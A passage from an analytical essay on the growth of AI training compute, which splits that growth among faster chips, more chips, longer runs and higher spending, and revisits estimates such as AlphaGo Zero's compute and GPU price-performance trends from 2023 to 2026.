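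Xception, published a month earlier, used newer chips. Between AlexNet and Xception, the number of chips rose 30-fold, while chip speed and training time each rose a little over fivefold. The number of chips therefore accounts for 50% of the growth, and speed and time for 25% each. I would not put much weight on either set of shares alone, but in both, hardware accounts for a quarter of the growth or less.

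The main source of growth also shifted from faster chips to extra chips. In the first two years, from AlexNet to VGG, faster chips supplied 41% of the growth, longer runs 35% and extra chips 24%. In the next two, from VGG to Xception, extra chips supplied 69% and faster chips 13%. This fits OpenAI's stages, since growth had to come from better GPUs and longer runs while researchers could not easily use many GPUs.

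Parallelism mattered so much because researchers will wait only so long for results. On two GPUs of the same type, Neural Architecture Search would have taken 31 years.

The Neural Architecture Search project trained 12,800 networks, each of which took about 1.5 × 10^17 operations by OpenAI's count, a third of AlexNet's total. OpenAI included all of them in the project's total, but if they count as experiments, they fall outside the usual definition of training compute. Xception's total does not depend on this choice. Compute doubled every 4.9 months between AlexNet and Xception, compared with every 4.0 months between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search.

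### What the largest runs cost

Techniques for using more chips raised the amount that a developer could usefully spend on one run, and developers did spend more. AlexNet used 11 chip-days. Four years later, Neural Architecture Search used 22,400, which would cost about 2,000 times as much at a constant price per chip-day.

Spending on training could rise quickly because it started low. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower. It pointed out that companies used most of their neural-network computing to run trained models, so they could divert existing chips to training. By comparison, the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on all computing hardware.

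Sevilla and colleagues collected rough cost estimates for three of the best-known large runs. The table lists these with the compute of each run. The compute figure for AlphaGo Zero is the one implied by OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and the other two are Epoch AI's current figures.

| System | Year | Estimated cost | Training compute | Operations per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 2017 | $35 million | 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 × 10^15 |
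| AlphaStar (the video game StarCraft II) | 2019 | $12 million | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 9 × 10^15 |
| GPT-3 (language) | 2020 | $4.6 million | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7 × 10^16 |

By these estimates, a dollar bought about 17 times as much computing for GPT-3 as for AlphaGo Zero less than three years earlier. Hardware does not improve that fast, so most of the difference must come from how people made the estimates. The $35 million figure comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which estimates what an outsider would pay to replicate the published experiments. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built the system, did not have to pay that price. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* points out that technology companies' internal costs can differ greatly from what customers pay for the same compute. OpenAI's judgement that the largest runs used hardware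 worth single-digit millions of dollars also suggests that $35 million overestimates DeepMind's own cost.

The motives for spending differed too. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought DeepMind publicity, while OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues say that without inside knowledge it is hard to tell whether such projects formed a new category or continued the trend.

### Why estimates of the pace differ

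OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is growth by a factor of about 11.5 per year. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.7 months, or a factor of about 4.3 per year. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in three years, or a factor of less than 1.3 per year.

| Data | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
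|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models | September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months |
| Same, without large-scale models | September 2012 to December 2017 | 24 | 4.5 months |
| Same, without large-scale models | 2012 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Same, large-scale models only | September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |
| Lyzhov, largest runs | 2018 to 2020 | 7 added to OpenAI's | over 2 years |

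Sample size explains little of the gap between the first two estimates, 3.4 and 5.7 months. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, they had twice as many systems as OpenAI and found almost the same doubling time, 3.7 months. That figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both estimates.

The choice of period matters more. Extending the data to early 2022 lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months. Fitting only the years after December 2017 gives 4.5 months, so compute appears to have grown faster in each part of the period than over the whole. This can happen because each part has its own fitted line, and the later line starts at about one-twentieth of the compute where the earlier one ends. The data are so scattered that differences of a month or two between doubling times mean little.

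Sevilla and colleagues instead think that a separate group of very large models split off in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, and that OpenAI mixed the two groups. A sample that starts with ordinary models and ends with very large ones will show steeper growth than either group had. The large models started with 100 to 1,000 times the training compute of the rest and then grew more slowly, doubling every 9.9 months (with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months).

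They are not confident that the large models form a separate group, and say the slower growth could be noise. They picked out the large models by eye, then found a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. Looser cut-offs, which raise the number of large models from 20 to 26 or 32, change the doubling time only from 10.3 months to 10.7 or 11.6. This stability is weak evidence for a separate group, because a line can be fitted to the upper edge of any scattered data. If the slower growth is real, they suggest it could be due to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limits on budgets, or large models that companies kept secret.

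Two points favour treating these models as a separate group. The companies behind them had made what Sevilla and colleagues call a drastic departure in funding, and Lyzhov showed that OpenAI's single trend failed soon after its publication. He estimated that staying on the trend until 2021 would have taken a run with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and he knew of no run larger than those on his chart.

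The stall Lyzhov reported depends heavily on its starting point. GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Lyzhov also put AlphaStar at 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about level with AlphaGo Zero. If AlphaGo Zero was an outlier, these comparisons reflect that one system more than the pace of growth. In 2024, Epoch AI treated AlphaGo Zero and its sister system AlphaGo Master as outliers and left them out of its main analysis of the largest models. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, but Epoch AI found some slowdown around 2018 either way.

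### The revised figure for AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI reported in 2018 that training compute had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Since AlexNet used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 1.4 × 10^23. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* also put AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP, listing it and AlphaGo Master as the first two models to pass that level. But Epoch AI's current table gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 220 times less than OpenAI's claim implies.

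The table gives no reason for the revision, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry on it. The most likely explanation is that the new figure leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that most of the system's compute was used to simulate games to generate data. Its standard counting method, like the NETtalk estimate, multiplies the operations in one pass through the network by three and then by the number of examples. It does not count the compute used to produce the examples.

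DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero contains enough detail to test this. The network had about 80 layers, each applying 256 filters to a 19-by-19 board, so evaluating one position took about 3.4 × 10^10 operations. DeepMind trained it on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. The standard method then gives 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which matches the figure in the table.

Playing the games required far more computation. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games and evaluated roughly 1,600 positions before each move. At about 200 moves a game, that comes to 3 × 10^23 operations. This is twice the total implied by OpenAI's headline figure, which is close for an estimate this rough. The two published figures are therefore compatible and measure different things.

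Training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero if the count includes the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate training data, and about 1,400-fold if it includes only the training of the network. The larger figure is right if training compute means every operation in the run that produced the model. It is also right for a question about spending, since DeepMind needed chips to play the games. But it makes the comparison with AlexNet uneven, because AlexNet learned from photographs that took no training compute to produce.

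On the narrower count, the largest system of the time was GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, rather than AlphaGo Zero. The current table lists GNMT at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Compute rose 14,000-fold from AlexNet to GNMT, doubling every 3.5 months, so the growth rate OpenAI reported does not depend on AlphaGo Zero. The GNMT figure is uncertain, however. OpenAI got almost the same number by multiplying the compute of a documented run by 32, its guess at how much more the production version needed. Without GNMT, the largest run of 2016 is Neural Architecture Search, and the doubling time from AlexNet is 4.0 months.

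The revision changes the stall Lyzhov found more than it changes the growth rate OpenAI reported. In the current table, the largest training run by mid-2018 is an image-recognition network at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used 36 times as much two years later, which is five doublings, whereas Lyzhov found less than one. The table instead shows an earlier slow stretch, from September 2016 to September 2019, when the record rose from 6.6 × 10^21 to 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than two doublings.

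A slowdown at that level would fit Epoch AI's tentative explanation for the slowdown around 2018. Epoch suggests that experiments until then were small compared with the compute already available, so developers could increase training compute quickly by assembling modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build.

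## How much of the growth since 2018 came from hardware?

Better chips have supplied roughly a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018, and spending on more chips and longer runs has supplied the rest. Most calculations put hardware's share between a fifth and a third, depending on which models are in the sample and whether hardware progress means speed per chip or speed per dollar.

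### The current growth rate

Growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of frontier models (those among the ten largest when released) still grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2018 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The estimate falls to 3.3 if the sample includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and rises to 4.8 if the fitted line is allowed to jump in 2018 as well as change slope.

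Training compute for language models grew faster at first because they started further behind. For notable language models, it grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024. For the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year in mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. The interval around that rate is wide, from 3.1 to 7.3. The estimate of 5 agrees with Epoch AI's dashboard, which uses the five largest language models and puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold.

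Measuring growth between two record-setting models gives a lower rate. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used just over five years earlier, or growth of 4.2 times a year. Starting from GPT-3 lowers the rate, though, because that model used almost three times as much compute as any earlier language model.

The latest part of the trend depends on very few models. In the table that Epoch AI publishes with its estimate of growth since 2010, only three models exceed 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Without them, the largest would be Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used nearly as much in December 2023.

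The table has no estimates for the flagship models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since March 2025. Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models, whose developers keep such details private, are limited beyond early 2025. The rate of 5 times a year is therefore measured up to about the middle of 2025 and extrapolated after that.

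Data centres are easier to observe than training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a June 2026 finding that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3 times growth a year. Training compute could have grown faster than that if runs also became longer, or more slowly if developers used the new capacity for other work.

Epoch AI's page on growth since 2010 also gives two slightly different rates, 4.4 times a year in its headline and 4.7 in its results table, where the interval is 4.3 to 5.2. Compounded over 15 years, the two rates give totals that differ by a factor of 2.7, but the choice between them changes hardware's share of the growth by only about one percentage point.

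### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The most direct evidence on what drove the growth comes from the training details of individual models. Epoch AI recorded chip speed, the number of chips and training time, where it could find them, for models released from 2018 onwards that ranked in the top ten by training compute at their release. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor against time. To see how much the results depended on particular models, it repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the data.

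| Factor | Yearly growth (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The shares follow from the medians. The natural logarithms of the three growth factors are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which add up to 1.29, and 0.34 divided by 1.29 is about 27%. (The rounded shares come to 101%.)

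Multiplying the three medians gives growth of 3.65 times a year, but the training compute of the same group of models grew 4.17 times a year. Missing data explain this gap better than a fourth factor would. Developers often disclose one detail and not another, so each growth rate is based on a somewhat different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models for which it had all three details, their product grew 4.27 times a year, which was not statistically significantly different from 4.17.

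Utilisation has trended slightly upward, which would account for about 7% of the growth, with an interval from zero to 12%. Including it would lower chip speed's share from 27% to 25%.

Chip speed has the narrowest range of the three factors. With the other two at their medians, moving chip speed from its 10th to its 90th percentile raises its share only from 24% to 29%. The uncertainty about clusters and training times matters more. Setting all three factors to the ends of their ranges that most lower or raise chip speed's share gives 21% and 35%, though such combinations are unlikely.

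Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with the top 5 and top 15 models and found no statistically significant difference. Among the top 5, though, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth instead of 40%, so the largest runs may have relied more on cluster size. The starting year affects the hardware estimate more. When the data start in 2017, chip speed grows by a factor of 1.6 a year instead of 1.4, which would raise its share of the growth to about a third if the other factors grew as before.

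Longer training runs account for 33% of the growth since 2018, up from 19 to 25% between AlexNet and the two large runs of 2016, while the number of chips accounts for a smaller share than it did then. Growth in training time may have slowed, however. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with an interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

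Because this split uses speed per chip, hardware's 27% includes speed that developers paid for through higher chip prices.

### What a training run costs

To split the growth between higher spending and more compute per dollar, you need to know how fast the cost of training has risen. Developers rarely publish their costs, so researchers estimate them from the hardware used. Cottier and colleagues did this for 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each in the top ten by training compute when it came out.

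Suppose a chip sells for $10,000. Cottier and colleagues multiply the price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, for a total of about $20,000. If training starts a year after the chip becomes available, better chips have reduced the hardware's value to about $14,600. It then loses value at a rate of 32% a year, or 54 cents an hour. The cost of the run is this hourly loss times the number of chip-hours, plus electricity, so 10 million chip-hours would cost $5.4 million before electricity.

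By this method, the cost of training frontier models grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs using cloud rental prices for the same chips. These costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. The cost of any one run is therefore much less certain than the growth rate.

The weakest part of the estimate is Google's TPUs, which 19 of the 41 cost figures involve. Google rents these chips out but doesn't sell them, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues instead took the geometric mean of the chip's estimated manufacturing cost and the estimated price of a comparable GPU. For the fourth-generation TPU, the two estimates were $2,203 and $12,119, and the mean was $5,176. Leaving out the TPU-based costs raises the growth rate to 3.0 times a year.

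Epoch AI's dashboard gives a still higher figure for cost growth, 3.5 times a year. It doesn't explain its method, but two differences probably account for most of the gap. One is the treatment of TPUs, which alone could raise the estimate from 2.4 to 3.0. The other is that the dashboard mainly covers frontier language models, whose compute has grown 5 times a year, while Cottier and colleagues studied frontier models of all kinds over an earlier period. If compute grows faster and chips improve at the same pace, costs have to grow faster too. Dividing 5 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4, close to the dashboard's figure.

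### Hardware's share in dollars

You can calculate hardware's share from these numbers either by comparing the growth of price-performance with the growth of compute, or by working out spending's share of the growth and assigning the rest to hardware. The table shows the results of both methods, using price-performance growth of 1.49 times a year.

| Models | Growth of compute | Growth of cost | Hardware's share, from price-performance | Hardware's share, as what spending leaves over |
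|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, all costs | 4.2 times | 2.4 times | 28% | 39% |
| Frontier models, without TPU-based costs | 4.2 times | 3.0 times | 28% | 23% |
| Frontier language models | 5 times | 3.5 times | 25% | 22% |

For frontier language models, hardware accounts for 25% of the growth and spending for 78% under the direct method, a total of 103%. In the first row of the table, the two together account for only 89%.

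The totals are not exactly 100% because the figures come from separate fits to different data and use different definitions. The compute trend in the first two rows covers models from 2018 to May 2024, the cost trend covers models from late 2015 to 2023, and the price-performance trend covers chips sold since 2023. Price-performance counts only what buyers spend on chips, which Cottier and colleagues find make up just 44% of the cost of a run. The rest of the server accounts for 29%, the network for 17% and energy for 9%. If the price of networking rises faster than that of chips, a dollar spent on training buys less compute than the chip figures imply. Higher utilisation has the opposite effect, because it raises compute without raising cost.

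An excess of three points is therefore not a concern. A shortfall of 11 points is harder to dismiss because it implies that operations bought per dollar grew by a factor of 1.75 a year, much faster than expected from chip prices. The TPU estimates are the most likely cause, since the shortfall disappears without them.

The direct method also depends on which estimate of price-performance you use. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, hardware would have accounted for only 16% of the growth in language models' compute.

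### The machines behind the models

The clusters used for training provide a partly independent check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, and fits trends to the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they first ran. Each year, the peak speed of these machines on 16-bit numbers grew by a factor of 2.5 and their hardware cost, after inflation, by a factor of 1.9. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of about 1.32 a year, so hardware accounted for 30% of the growth in speed and spending for 70%.

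In the same data, hardware's share of the growth depends on whether progress is measured per chip or per dollar. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so hardware supplied half of the growth when measured per chip. But the cost per chip, including its part of the server and network, rose by about 19% a year. Counting that increase as spending lowers hardware's share to 30%.

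Comparing the record-holding machines at either end of the period gives hardware an even smaller share. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. xAI's Colossus led in March 2025 with 200,000 chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. Colossus had over 50 times the speed at about 35 times the cost, so hardware accounts for only about a tenth of the growth. This comparison probably understates hardware progress because public projects often get larger discounts, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Their cost figures can also be wrong by a factor of three.

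Training compute depends on how long a run lasts as well as on the computer's speed. Pilz and colleagues use growth in training time of 1.4 times a year. At that rate, the compute of a run that uses the whole machine would grow 3.5 times a year (2.5 × 1.4) and its cost 2.7 times (1.9 × 1.4). Speed per dollar would still grow 1.32 times a year, but it would account for only 22% of the total growth in compute.

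Longer runs also help explain why the cost of these machines grew more slowly than the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for training runs. The rising cost of research staff, which Pilz and colleagues give as a second reason, can't be part of the explanation, because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy. Cottier and colleagues studied staff costs separately, for four models.

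The choice of machines is a better second explanation. When Cottier and colleagues estimated the purchase cost of the hardware, without counting training time, it still grew 2.5 times a year. Their sample consists of clusters that trained frontier models, while the supercomputer sample includes government machines, which were already expensive in 2019 and grew more slowly afterwards. The speed of leading public machines rose 1.9 times a year, compared with 2.7 times for company-owned ones.

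Counting each chip's speed in the fastest number format it supports, the total speed of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 3.0 a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for longer runs gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in frontier training compute since 2018. The match is less convincing because Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is better for the machines that matter most here, since the data include about half of those used for the 25 largest training runs.

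Throughout the period, the largest company machines were also about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. Developers could have made a single run considerably larger by using more of the hardware they already had.

### What the companies spend

Developers have become more secretive about individual models, so their total computing capacity and spending have become more useful evidence. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, which means computing power grew about fourfold a year.

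Computing power per watt therefore improved by a factor of about 1.34 a year, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers. If OpenAI's spending had risen in line with its electricity use, hardware would account for about a fifth of the growth. But spending and electricity use can grow at different rates, because a company can pay more for a chip that uses the same amount of electricity. Epoch AI also calculated the computing power from the electrical capacity, using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had, so the 1.34 figure isn't a separate measurement of hardware progress.

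Spending figures avoid the second problem. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026), Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year. With computing power growing fourfold a year, hardware again accounts for about a fifth of the growth.

Anthropic's spending has grown faster, at 4 times a year. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from a filing that compute costs reached 58% of revenue in that quarter. There is no comparable series for Anthropic's computing power. If a dollar bought 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, Anthropic's computing power would have grown 5 to 6 times a year, and hardware's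 share of that growth would be between 16 and 23%.

Both companies mostly rent their chips, so how much compute they get per dollar depends on the rental market as well as on the hardware. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A developer that kept renting the same chips at those prices would have spent more without getting more compute. In a year like that, growth in spending overstates growth in compute, even though the chips on sale keep getting better.

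Company spending also covers much more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for users. GPT-4.5 had the largest training run of the models OpenAI released in the following months. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Using values near the middle of those ranges, the run cost $400 million to $500 million, no more than a tenth of the research and development total. At the top of every range, it would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of that total.

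Because so much of a developer's compute budget goes to other uses, its largest training run can grow faster or slower than its total spending for several years. OpenAI could have doubled the cost of GPT-4.5 by moving less than a tenth of its 2024 compute budget from experiments and other models. It could also have tripled that budget and spent the whole increase on serving users, which would have left the training run the same size.

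## How does the measure of hardware progress change its share?

Hardware progress accounts for between 16% and 30% of the fivefold yearly growth in language models' training compute, depending on the measure used. Even Epoch AI's two estimates of growth in performance per dollar, 49% and 30% a year, cover different years and price different things.

### What a dollar bought between 2023 and 2025

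The 49% figure comes from estimates of chip sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold by the money that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The measure averages performance per dollar across 24 kinds of chip, weighted by each chip's share of spending in the quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 accounted for 53% of spending and gave 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The GB200 accounted for another 26%, at 1.76 times. Google's TPU v6e gave 5.88 times as much but accounted for less than 3% of spending. The average for the quarter was 2.3 times.

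A steady-growth curve fitted to performance per dollar over the 12 quarters rises 49% a year (90% interval 36 to 66%, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years). Actual growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money still went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. By the end of 2025 it was levelling off again, with the last quarter only 2 or 3% better than the one before.

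Because the series is so short, the growth rate depends on how it is calculated. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. The fitted curve gives a higher rate because most of the early quarters were flat and the last few were all high. The three years include only one full change of chip generation, so they can't show how often such jumps occur.

Some changes in average performance per dollar have little to do with engineering. The H20, a chip that Nvidia sold in China while US export controls kept its better chips out, gave about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 10% of spending in late 2024, and without it that quarter's average would have been about 9% higher. The H100's own performance per dollar rose 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, although its design stayed the same. Part of that increase came from a fall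 in its price from $30,000 to $26,000, and the rest came from adjusting for inflation.

### Shorter numbers and specialised circuits

This estimate measures performance in bit-operations, which are a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits. A chip that doubles its speed by halving that length therefore scores no better.

Training compute counts every operation equally, however long the numbers are, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets roughly twice as much training compute per dollar from the same chips. If every frontier developer had made that switch during the three years, operations per dollar would have grown by a factor of about 1.88 a year, and hardware's share would be 39%. That figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) notes that training often uses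 longer numbers than the shortest a chip supports, because shorter ones can make a model less accurate.

Comparing Nvidia's P100 with its GB300 shows the effect of number formats most clearly. Over the nine years between the two chips, performance grew 200-fold, or 80% a year, and performance per dollar grew 37-fold, or 49% a year. Epoch AI also lists both chips' speeds in particular formats, so the comparison can be repeated using numbers of the same length.

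| Measure of performance | Gain per chip | Yearly growth per chip | Gain per dollar | Yearly growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit operations | 8.6-fold | 27% | 1.6-fold | 5% |
| 16-bit operations | 130-fold | 72% | 24-fold | 42% |
| Bit-operations | 200-fold | 80% | 37-fold | 49% |

Every row uses the same chips and prices. The large gap between the first two rows comes mainly from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers instead of one pair at a time. Nvidia's V100 of 2017 did 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its ordinary circuits and 120 trillion on its tensor cores. The P100 had no tensor cores, so the 16-bit row includes the one-time gain from adding them.

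The gap between the last two rows suggests that the GB300 gets its highest score with numbers shorter than 16 bits. A developer training in 16-bit numbers would get only about two-thirds of the improvement. Reducing the GB300's performance figure by a third in the sales data and refitting the curve lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year.

Another chip comparison appears to mix number formats. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100 and does 17 times as much computation per dollar. With 16-bit numbers on both chips, the gain is about 9-fold. The 17-fold figure probably counts 8-bit operations on the H100, which the chip does twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

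Estimates of speed per chip differ for similar reasons. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found growth of 36% a year in 16-bit operations and treated tensor cores as an additional gain. At that rate, the fourfold jump in the V100 would have taken four and a half years. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations grew around 20% a year, not counting gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who looked only at Nvidia's data-centre chips, found growth of 62% a year.

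### Chips, servers and profit margins

The 49% estimate uses the price of only the chip and the card or module it is mounted on. The 30% estimate, from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), uses one-eighth of the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server. Epoch AI explains that this includes the cost of the server and the connections between its chips. The 30% estimate also adjusts for inflation with an index of producer prices in the data industry, whereas the newer 49% estimate uses consumer prices.

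Epoch AI's 2023 study falls between the two. It found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years (39% a year) for 33 GPUs used in machine learning, and every 2.5 years (32% a year) for GPUs in general. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found almost the same doubling time for GPUs in general, 2.46 years.

The price of a chip also includes the seller's profit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, puts Nvidia's gross margin at about 75%, so its prices are about four times its production costs. If the margin fell to 50%, prices would halve and performance per dollar would double without any improvement in the chips.

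Sales data for the whole market give a similar result. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to the quarterly figures behind the 49% estimate. Epoch AI estimates that components for four chip designers cost roughly $53 billion that year, about a quarter of what buyers spent. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, so the ratio is approximate.

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. These prices exclude any margin like Nvidia's, which is probably the main reason the TPU v6e looks so cheap. If the GB300 were priced at a quarter of what buyers pay, it would give about nine times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its normal price, compared with 5.88 times for the TPU v6e.

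This difference in treatment doesn't seem to have inflated the growth rate. Performance per dollar for Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300) grew 46% a year between the first quarter and the last, compared with 40% for the whole market.

The margin belongs in any estimate of how much compute a fixed budget buys, because the developer has to pay it. Including it in an estimate of how fast chip design and manufacturing improve would be misleading.

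### Rental and memory prices in 2026

The sales data end in December 2025, and prices rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI linked the 30% rise in GPU rental prices reported in May to Anthropic and OpenAI buying up scarce capacity. More increases followed. Stanciuc reports that Amazon's cloud business had raised its GPU prices by 20% by August. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17 to 21% from October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026).

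Suppose rents for new and old chips both rise 30% in a year when new chips give 49% more performance per dollar of purchase price. Operations per rental dollar then grow only 15%, and hardware's share of fivefold compute growth drops to 8% for that year. If the new chips gave only 30% more, the higher rents would cancel the improvement.

Rental prices are hard to measure, though. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The gap is about as large as the whole rise reported in May.

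At the latest rental prices, the older H100 gives more peak speed per dollar than the newer Blackwell B200. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, which is 2.7 to 3.5 times what the H100 cost to rent in October. The B200's peak speed on 16-bit numbers is only 2.2 times the H100's, so it gave 18 to 36% less of that speed for each dollar. I would treat this comparison as rough, since the prices are six weeks apart and may come from different kinds of contract. At purchase prices, however, Blackwell chips give about twice as much for the money as the H100.

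Memory has become much more expensive too. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports estimates that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. This implies that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. A fast form of DRAM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and servers also contain ordinary memory.

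Manufacturers are passing the increase on. According to Stanciuc, server assemblers have told large customers that many Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027 will cost over 15% more. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) describes increases of that size months after buyers had signed contracts.

A 15% price rise would cut a 49% yearly improvement to 30%, and a 45% rise would cut it to 3%. But these would be one-time losses. Spread over ten years, a 15% rise would lower yearly growth by only one or two percentage points, and memory prices could fall again. Estimates based on the chip alone would also leave out part of the increase, because some of the memory is elsewhere in the server.

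### Peak speed and useful work

All of these estimates use manufacturers' peak speeds, which are higher than the speeds chips achieve in training. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory capacity and memory speed each doubled about every four years, while peak computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Over nine years at those rates, computing speed rises 15-fold and memory speed less than fivefold.

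If chips spent more and more of their time waiting for data, peak speeds would overstate hardware progress. That doesn't appear to have happened in large training runs, where utilisation has risen slightly.

Peak speed can understate how much hardware has improved at running finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running models isn't part of training compute, but this gap may help explain why customers pay more for Blackwell chips than their peak speed seems to justify.

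### From rates to shares

The table converts the main estimates into shares of the fivefold yearly growth in language models' training compute.

| Measure of hardware progress | Yearly growth | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar, whole servers (Rahman) | 1.30 times | 16% |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit, without tensor cores (Rahman) | 1.36 times | 19% |
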